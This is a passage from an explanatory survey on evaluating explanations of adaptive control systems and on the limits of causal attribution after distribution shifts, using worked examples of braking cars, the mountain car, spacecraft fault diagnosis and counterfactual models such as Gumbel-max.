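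Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether people find the explanations useful, and leave this to future work.

### Prediction, fault-finding and trust

The field has no accepted standard of evaluation, so researchers often measure different things and call them all usefulness. A person may predict a system well without noticing its faults. Someone who has watched the car stop for a cyclist ten times will predict the eleventh stop correctly, even though the planner would have hit the cyclist without the emergency brakes. CW-Net's track tests are the best evidence here that explanations can help people find faults, but they involve two cases that MIT and Motional chose to describe.

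Testing fault-finding separately is more informative. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) does this for LangXRL, a system that explains a learned controller in ordinary language. The study recruited seven developers and seven end users for a driving task and a StarCraft II task, with helping developers detect abnormal behaviour as a separate goal.

People's impressions of an explanation are a poor substitute for such tests. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked users to identify the goal of an agent playing Ms. Pacman from an explanation of its decisions. Only one of four explanation methods helped users do better than guessing. Users were generally overconfident, and their accuracy did not correlate with how easy they rated the task or how well they said they understood the explanation. CausalXRL's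 ratings for explanation quality and trust, mostly above 4 out of 5, should therefore count for less than its prediction results, though those come from only eight people.

Trust is useful only if it depends on whether the system is right. Suppose passengers take 20 trips in cars that have lowered their speed. On ten trips the new speed is safe, on ten it is still too high, and the passengers can intervene. The results might be as follows:

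| Explanation | Interventions on safe trips | Interventions on unsafe trips | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Reassuring | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Informative | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 18 of 20 |

The reassuring explanation increases trust but does not improve anyone's decisions. The informative one leaves total interventions at ten, so a study that measured only average trust would find no effect, even though correct decisions nearly doubled. To measure warranted trust, a study needs cases in which the system is wrong and a record of what people did in each. The driver who became more careful near the cyclist showed warranted distrust, but a single case cannot show how often an explanation would cause needless caution.

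### Did anyone test a real adaptation?

None of the evaluations described here for CW-Net, action influence models, CEMA, CausalXRL and EARL combined a real distribution shift with a controller that adapted to it. The StarCraft participants watched a recording of an agent, and the novel tasks only recombined familiar causes. The bike-sharing controller responded to changes in demand, but demand had varied in the same way during training, so there was no distribution shift. Its network also stayed fixed while EARL generated the explanations.

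If a study tests people's predictions only before conditions change, a wrong explanation and the right one would score the same. For example, a passenger may believe that a car slows down because the road is damp, when the cause is its worn tyres. The passenger can predict the car's speed correctly for weeks, as long as the tyres stay worn. The mistake becomes visible when a mechanic fits new tyres and the car drives at 20 metres per second on the same damp road.

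The CW-Net example involving a cyclist comes closest to a runtime adaptation. The emergency system overrode the planner when the car got too close, much as a Simplex monitor switches to a safe controller. However, the planner's mistake came from an existing gap in what it could detect, and there was no evidence that conditions had changed. CW-Net explained the planner's choice rather than the switch to emergency braking.

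## When does causal attribution fail after a change in conditions?

After a distribution shift, several causes may fit everything a car has recorded. An experiment can sometimes tell them apart. For example, fitting new tyres can show whether worn tyres made the car slow down. But many attributions are never tested this clearly, and some questions about a particular trip can't be answered even with perfect experiments.

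### Different changes with the same trace

The mountain car, the test problem from the work on causal repair, shows how this happens. At each step, its velocity changes by

0.0015 · throttle − 0.0025 · cos(3 · position)

where 0.0015 is the engine's power and 0.0025 the steepness of the hill. At position 0, on the right-hand slope, the hill is stronger than the engine, so the car loses 0.0010 per step even at full throttle. Suppose the loss grows to 0.0013. The engine may have weakened to 0.0012, or the hill may have steepened to 0.0028. Half of each change would have the same effect. Repeating the measurement would make the figure of 0.0013 more precise, but it would never reveal the cause. A different test can:

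| Test | Before the shift | Weaker engine | Steeper hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0, full throttle | −0.00100 | −0.00130 | −0.00130 |
| Position −0.5, full throttle | +0.00132 | +0.00102 | +0.00130 |
| Position 0, no throttle | −0.00250 | −0.00250 | −0.00280 |

Position −0.5 is almost at the bottom of the valley, where steepness has little effect. The weaker engine still slows the car by 0.0003 per step there, while the steeper hill slows it by only about 0.00002. If each measurement had a standard deviation of 0.0003, about 13 measurements would be enough to distinguish the two causes with a 5% chance of error.

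Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, measure how well the true explanation can be told apart from the wrong ones. For each wrong explanation, they average the squared gap between its predicted measurements and those of the true explanation, relative to the noise. The smallest of these averages is the system's diagnosability. If it is zero, at least one wrong explanation makes the same predictions as the true one, and no amount of data from the same commands will separate them. Different commands might. For example, a car with a weak brake behaves like a healthy one until it brakes, so lightly tapping the brakes would expose the fault.

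To separate the possible faults, the method chooses commands that maximise the geometric mean of the gaps between all pairs of explanations. If any pair is identical, the geometric mean is zero, whereas an ordinary average could still be large because another pair is far apart. In simulations of a Mars satellite with reduced torque about one of its axes, ordinary steering commands led to a wrong identification in more than 45% of trials, even with a long record. The method's commands quickly reduced the error rate.

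### The cost and danger of testing

The test at position −0.5 doesn't set the mountain car back, because the car starts there. Coasting at position 0 makes the car lose 0.0025 in velocity per step instead of 0.0010, so it may no longer reach the top.

Gentle tests disrupt the system less but reveal less. In one of the satellite trials, small, brief test commands hardly changed the satellite's attitude from its normal course, yet were enough to identify the fault. When Kong and colleagues halved the limit on command strength, identification became less reliable. Braking hard would measure a road's grip well, but the car behind might not stop in time.

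A planner can consider both the danger of a test action and the information it would provide. Caltech's *new approach to autonomous vehicle safety* describes s-FEAST, an algorithm that takes over when a spacecraft receives unexpected data. It simulates many possible futures for its test actions, including faulty sensor readings, and picks the actions most likely to find the fault without causing a collision. The researchers tried it on a robot that floats on air bearings and on a ground vehicle. Caltech calls both experiments successful but gives no error rates. *Sensor Placement for Online Fault Diagnosis* (2022) instead restricts testing to configurations that satisfy a set of safety rules.

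The safety of a test can depend on the fault it is meant to find. A light tap on the brakes is harmless if the tyres are worn and the road is damp, but it could start a skid on ice. The planner therefore has to check that each test is safe under every explanation that is still possible.

### When the controller reacts to what it affects

Data from normal driving can mislead because the controller adjusts its actions to the conditions. Suppose each unit of throttle adds 1 km/h per second to a car's speed, and its cruise controller senses hills and offsets 80% of their effect. On a hill that would slow the car by 2.5 km/h per second, the controller applies 2 units and the car slows by 0.5. On a hill that would slow it by 5, the controller applies 4 units and the car slows by 1. In the log, the car loses speed faster when the throttle is higher, so an analyst who ignored the hills would conclude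 that the throttle slows the car down. The hills confound the relationship because they affect both the throttle and the speed.

Adaptation makes the cause of a change harder to identify. If the engine weakens so that each unit of throttle adds only 0.8 km/h per second, an adaptive controller may learn to apply 2.5 units on the first hill. The car then loses 0.5 km/h per second, as before, so its speed doesn't reveal the fault. The log shows the extra throttle, but it would show the same throttle and the same loss of speed for a car with a healthy engine on a hill that slows it by 3 km/h per second.

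One remedy is to record every condition the controller reacts to and compare moments when those conditions were the same. However, a controller without randomness always applies the same throttle on the same hill, so the log contains no cases where the throttle differed under the same conditions.

The car can create the missing comparisons by flipping a coin to decide whether to add or subtract half a unit of throttle. The flip doesn't depend on the hill, so the average difference in speed change between heads and tails is the effect of one unit of throttle, which is 1 for the healthy engine and 0.8 for the weak one. If hills and wind make the speed change vary with a standard deviation of 1 km/h per second, the car needs about 1,100 flips to tell the engines apart with a 5% chance of error. At one flip per second, that takes 18 minutes. Throttle changes twice as large would need about 270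 flips, but the passengers might notice them.

Some changes in inputs are nearly as useful as random assignment for identifying causes. A fleet operator can assign changes randomly by sending new software to a randomly chosen half of its cars first. A passenger who asks for a lower speed to enjoy the view changes the throttle for a reason unrelated to the engine, which is also useful if the car logs the request.

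Small nudges to the throttle measure its effect only near its usual setting, and the response at full throttle may differ. The car also can't randomise the hills or the weather. Random inputs can therefore show what the car's actions do, which helps predict whether a new behaviour will work, but they may not show what has changed in the surroundings.

### Did the adaptation prevent the crash?

Suppose we could run any experiment we liked. Let X be 1 if the car adapts and 0 if it doesn't, let Y be 1 if it crashes, and let U be a hidden fair coin that lands on 0 or 1. Consider two causal models:

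Y = U

Y = X xor U

In the second model, the car crashes if exactly one of X and U is 1. In both models, it crashes half the time whether or not it adapts, so no experiment on X can distinguish them. If the car adapted and did not crash, then in the first model U was 0, and the car would have been safe anyway. In the second model U was 1, and the car would have crashed without the adaptation. The claim "the adaptation prevented the crash" is therefore false in the first model and true in the second.

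This adaptation is useless on average, since in the second model it causes as many crashes as it prevents. Useful adaptations leave less room for disagreement. If the probability of a crash is p₀ without the adaptation and p₁ with it, the probability that it prevented a crash on a trip that ended safely is at least

max(0, p₀ − p₁) / (1 − p₁)

and at most

min(1, p₀ / (1 − p₁))

| Crash probability without adaptation | With adaptation | Probability that it prevented a crash on a safe trip |
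|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0–100% |
| 50% | 20% | 38–63% |
| 95% | 5% | 95–100% |
| 10% | 1% | 9–10% |

The last row is the most realistic because crashes are rare. The adaptation eliminates nine out of ten crashes, but there is only about a 10% chance that it prevented a crash on any given safe trip. A fleet operator could truthfully say that the adaptation prevents crashes, but would need evidence from a specific trip to say that it prevented one then, such as a measurement showing that grip was too low for the old speed.

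The range also narrows if we assume monotonicity, which means that the adaptation never causes a crash that would not have happened otherwise. The true value is then the lower figure. Physics supports this assumption for stopping distances, as in the earlier comparison of stops from 18 and 20 metres per second. It is less convincing for collisions in general because another driver may run into an unusually slow car.

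### The Gumbel-max assumption and its alternative

Monotonicity settles the matter only when there are two possible actions and two possible outcomes. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability under the actual action | Under the other action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
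| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

Suppose outcome 2 happened. Two causal models can share all these probabilities, yet in one the other action would certainly have led to outcome 3, and in the other to outcome 4. Outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the other action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with an assumption they call counterfactual stability. If p and p′ are the probabilities under the actual and the other action, outcome j can replace the observed outcome i only if

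p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

The ratio is 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so only outcome 4 could have replaced outcome 2.

A Gumbel-max model meets this condition. It adds a random number gⱼ, drawn from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), to the logarithm of each outcome's probability pⱼ. The outcome with the largest total, log pⱼ + gⱼ, happens. To answer a counterfactual question, the software draws random numbers consistent with what happened, keeps them while substituting the new probabilities, and finds the new largest total. In the example, this gives a 77% chance that outcome 2 would still have happened and a 23% chance of outcome 4.

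Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that many other models fit the same data equally well, so the precision of these figures comes from the assumption. In the hidden-coin example, adapting changes neither outcome's probability, so both ratios are 1 and neither outcome can replace the other. A Gumbel-max model would therefore always imply that the adaptation made no difference, even if the truth were Y = X xor U.

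The alternative is to report the range of answers across all the models that fit. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives formulas for this range. A Markov decision process specifies states, actions and the probability of each next state. In one small example, the counterfactual probabilities of two possible next states could each be anywhere from 0 to 1, although a Gumbel-max model gave 0.35 and 0.65.

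A range from 0 to 1 is useless, so they assume counterfactual stability and add their own monotonicity assumption. Under monotonicity, observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual, and an outcome that could have happened but did not cannot become more likely. In the small example, these assumptions give exact values of 0.4 and 0.6. Two reasonable sets of assumptions therefore give different exact answers. In larger simulations, the range averaged 0.08 wide in a fairly predictable grid world and 0.55 in a more random one.

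Lally and colleagues then look for alternative actions that would have done best in the worst case across all these models. On the Frozen Lake test, their choices had an average worst-case score of 37.3, compared with 2.6 for choices based on a Gumbel-max model. This comparison favours their method because it optimises the worst case. In one simulated medical case, the Gumbel-max choices did better on average.

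The assumption also affects how much blame an agent's decisions receive. In a follow-up paper, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) calculated how many of an agent's actions would have had to change to reach a target score. The Gumbel-max model often gave too low a number. An engineer who relied on it might correct one of a car's braking decisions when two or three needed correcting.

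### When the causal graph is out of date

These ranges cover only models with the variables and possible transitions that the modeller included. Oberst and Sontag show that an evaluation can be wrong when variables are missing. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, whose treatment took their glucose level and diabetes status into account, then hid both variables from the model that learned from the records. A new treatment policy looked better than the original under three evaluation methods, including the Gumbel-max counterfactuals, but was worse in the full simulator.

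In about 10% of the records, the patient had died but the model predicted that the new policy would probably have saved them. For one such patient, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because most patients whose other vital signs were normal went home when treatment stopped. A doctor could find the mistake by reading the patient's chart, which contains information that the model lacks. Similarly, a mechanic's inspection can reveal a model's mistakes about a car.

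Software can also check whether any explanation on its list fits the data. In another test by Kong and colleagues, on a simulated pair of water tanks, the true fault was missing from the list in 20% of trials. Without a check, the method eventually chose a listed fault in every such trial. Kong and colleagues then added a statistical test that rejects explanations whose predictions fit badly. If the test rejects them all, the method starts again with equal probabilities. With both additions, the error rate fell to almost zero as the record grew longer. This works only if the missing fault produces measurements that no listed fault can explain. If a polished road surface reduces grip exactly as worn tyres do, and polished roads are not on the list, the software will still diagnose worn tyres.

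A change can also add an arrow to the graph. Suppose a car's causal model has no arrow from temperature to grip, and a garage fits summer tyres, which lose grip in the cold. On damp roads, the tyres' grip is 0.65 on warm days and 0.5 on cold ones. If half the stops are on cold days, the software estimates a grip of 0.575 and calculates that the car can stop from 19 metres per second in 32 metres. On a cold morning, the car needs 37 metres and overshoots its 35-metre limit.

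The prediction errors vary with temperature, since the car stops later than predicted on cold days and sooner on warm ones. The software should therefore check whether its errors depend on any recorded variable that the graph doesn't connect to grip. If they do, it can add an arrow from that variable to grip and estimate grip again. A car without a thermometer would have to use a variable related to temperature, such as the time of day.

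A change in conditions can also remove an arrow from the causal graph. If a cable breaks, the brake command no longer affects the brakes. A model that can only adjust its estimate of grip would then wrongly estimate that the road has almost none.

### Compared with what?

The effect attributed to a cause can change with the baseline, even when everyone agrees on the facts. In the earlier example, the car braked late in 7.5% of stops in spring and 32.5% this autumn. Shapley values, which split joint effects equally, assigned 9 of the extra 25 percentage points to the tyres. If we instead compare this autumn with last autumn, when the weather was the same but the tyres were good, the rate rose from 17.5% to 32.5%, and the tyres account for all 15 points. Both results are correct, but someone who hears only "9 points" or "15 points" can't tell which comparison it came from.

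The same is true of a single stop. With worn tyres on a damp road, the car needed 41 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. New tyres would have shortened this to 31 metres. If tyres at the legal minimum tread have a grip of 0.56, the car would have stopped in 36 metres with them, still overshooting by a metre. The wear then caused the overshoot compared with new tyres, but not compared with barely legal ones. The owner may prefer the second comparison and the car's maker the first.

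Causal attribution also requires a baseline outcome to compare with what happened. In a grid world studied by Lally and colleagues, an agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire in most cases, but it would not have reached its goal. Changing two actions would have got it to the goal more than 60% of the time. The number of decisions at fault therefore depends on whether the baseline is avoiding the fire or reaching the goal.

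The choice of variables has a similar effect. Suppose that either replacing any two tyres or having a dry road would have prevented the overshoot. If the model has one variable for the whole set of tyres, the tyres and the dampness each have a responsibility of 1 under the first definition used by Yaacov and colleagues. If each tyre has its own variable, its responsibility is only 1/2, so the dampness looks more important than any single tyre. Even with fixed variables, there can be several valid answers. Lu and colleagues note that when a controller has two outputs, such as steering and throttle, their search can reach different repairs depending on which output it first moves back towards the original.

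Engineers can prevent some arguments by choosing the variables and the baseline before anything goes wrong. They can start with the operational design domain. If the maker specified that the car works on damp roads, dampness is a normal condition, and engineers should look for something that departed from the specification. They should also state the baseline in their report, for example "compared with new tyres", and mention any other reasonable baseline that would reverse the conclusion.

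### Deciding on little data

A car has the least data about its new conditions just after they change, when it most needs to choose a new behaviour. Counting successful stops is a slow way to learn whether the new behaviour works. If the car makes ten stops at its new speed without overshooting, we can be 95% confident only that the probability of an overshoot is below 26%. After 100 such stops, the limit is 3%, and after 300 it is 1%. At 20 stops a day, 300 would take 15 days, and the conditions may have changed again by then.

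A causal model can speed this up because the car needs to learn only the part that changed. If only grip has changed, the formula for stopping distance still holds, and each stop measures grip for every speed. Suppose these measurements average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After four stops, grip is probably between 0.45 and 0.55. If it is 0.45, the car needs 37 metres to stop from 18 metres per second but only 33 from 17, so it should choose 17 for now. After 16 stops, all within one day, the range narrows to about 0.48 to 0.52, and the car can raise its speed to 18.

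The formula relies on the assumption that only grip has changed, which is least certain just after a shift. If the brakes also respond more slowly, it will predict stopping distances that are too short. The car should therefore compare each predicted stopping distance with the actual one and slow down again if the errors grow.

Waiting for more data reduces errors due to noise, but the car goes longer without a diagnosis. In the tests by Kong and colleagues, the delay before an identification grew in proportion to the number of measurements used for each decision.

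Counterfactual questions need even more data. Lally and colleagues calculated a range for the score that a better policy would have achieved in a grid world, first with transition probabilities learned from simulated paths and then with the exact ones. The true average score was 333. Averaged over 100 observed paths, the ranges were as follows:

| Paths used to learn the probabilities | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
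|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

The difference between 215 and 138 comes from limited data, and more paths would remove it. The remaining 138 would persist with any number of paths, because many causal models fit the same probabilities. A robot whose conditions have just changed will have far fewer than 10,000 runs, so its range should be even wider.

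### Acting under several explanations

A system can act without resolving every uncertainty. *Certified Task-Conditioned Active Observability* (2026) proposes grouping possible states whose differences don't affect the current task, so that an agent tests only for differences that do. The car can choose a speed for the next damp kilometre without determining whether worn tyres or a polished road has reduced its grip to 0.5. The cause does matter if the car is about to turn onto another road, and a mechanic would also need to know it.

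Sometimes the possible explanations require opposite actions. If a car slows down less than its brake command should make it, the brakes may have overheated, and pressing harder would help. Or the wheels may have locked, and the car should release the brakes a little. Existing data may show which has happened, because a locked wheel turns more slowly than the car is moving. If the wheel sensors have failed, the car can ease off the throttle early and leave more distance to the car in front, which helps whether the brakes have overheated or the wheels have locked.

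If a mistake would be serious and caution sacrifices little, the right choice is an action that is safe under every remaining explanation. Suppose a lower speed adds two minutes to a trip, and we consider a crash as bad as 100,000 minutes of delay. The lower speed is then worthwhile if it reduces the probability of a crash by at least 1 in 50,000. The car should therefore guard against some unlikely explanations, but it could not drive at all if it guarded against every conceivable one. If caution sacrifices a lot, a safe test is often better. For example, a delivery robot that would otherwise stay parked for a week could spend 18 minutes on small random nudges in an empty yard.

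Stopping is not always safe. Spacecraft have traditionally entered a "safe mode" and waited for engineers on the ground to find the fault, but as Caltech points out, a spacecraft on course for an asteroid may not have time to wait. A car can safely stop in its lane if the problem is worn tyres and the road behind it is empty, but stopping is dangerous if the problem is fog, because drivers behind can't see the car. The planner therefore has to evaluate a fallback such as stopping under each explanation, as it does any other action.

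The report should then list the remaining explanations and how someone could tell them apart. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) describes a diagnostic program that labels each possible fault. Labels such as "sure", "discriminable" and "nondiscriminable" show whether any plan of action would determine if the fault is present. An engineer who reads "nondiscriminable" knows that the spacecraft can't determine this by itself.

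The probabilities assigned to explanations can also reflect prior assumptions rather than data. Suppose the mountain car's software initially assigns a weak engine twice the probability of a steep hill. A thousand runs through position 0 at full throttle will leave that ratio unchanged, because both explanations predict the same motion there. A report of "67% engine, 33% hill" after those runs would only repeat the initial guess. The report should therefore state which probabilities come from the data and which from prior assumptions.

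For the braking car, a report to an engineer might read: "Grip on damp roads has fallen from 0.65 to about 0.5, based on 16 stops. Worn tyres or a polished road could explain this. The car has limited its speed to 18 metres per second, from which it can stop in time on a damp road whichever the cause. It has not tested this speed in heavy rain. A tread measurement or a stop on a different damp road would help identify the cause. The data do not show whether the lower speed prevented a collision today." If the tread is good and grip is 0.65 on other damp roads, the car can return to 20 metres per second on those roads and keep the lower limit only on the polished one.
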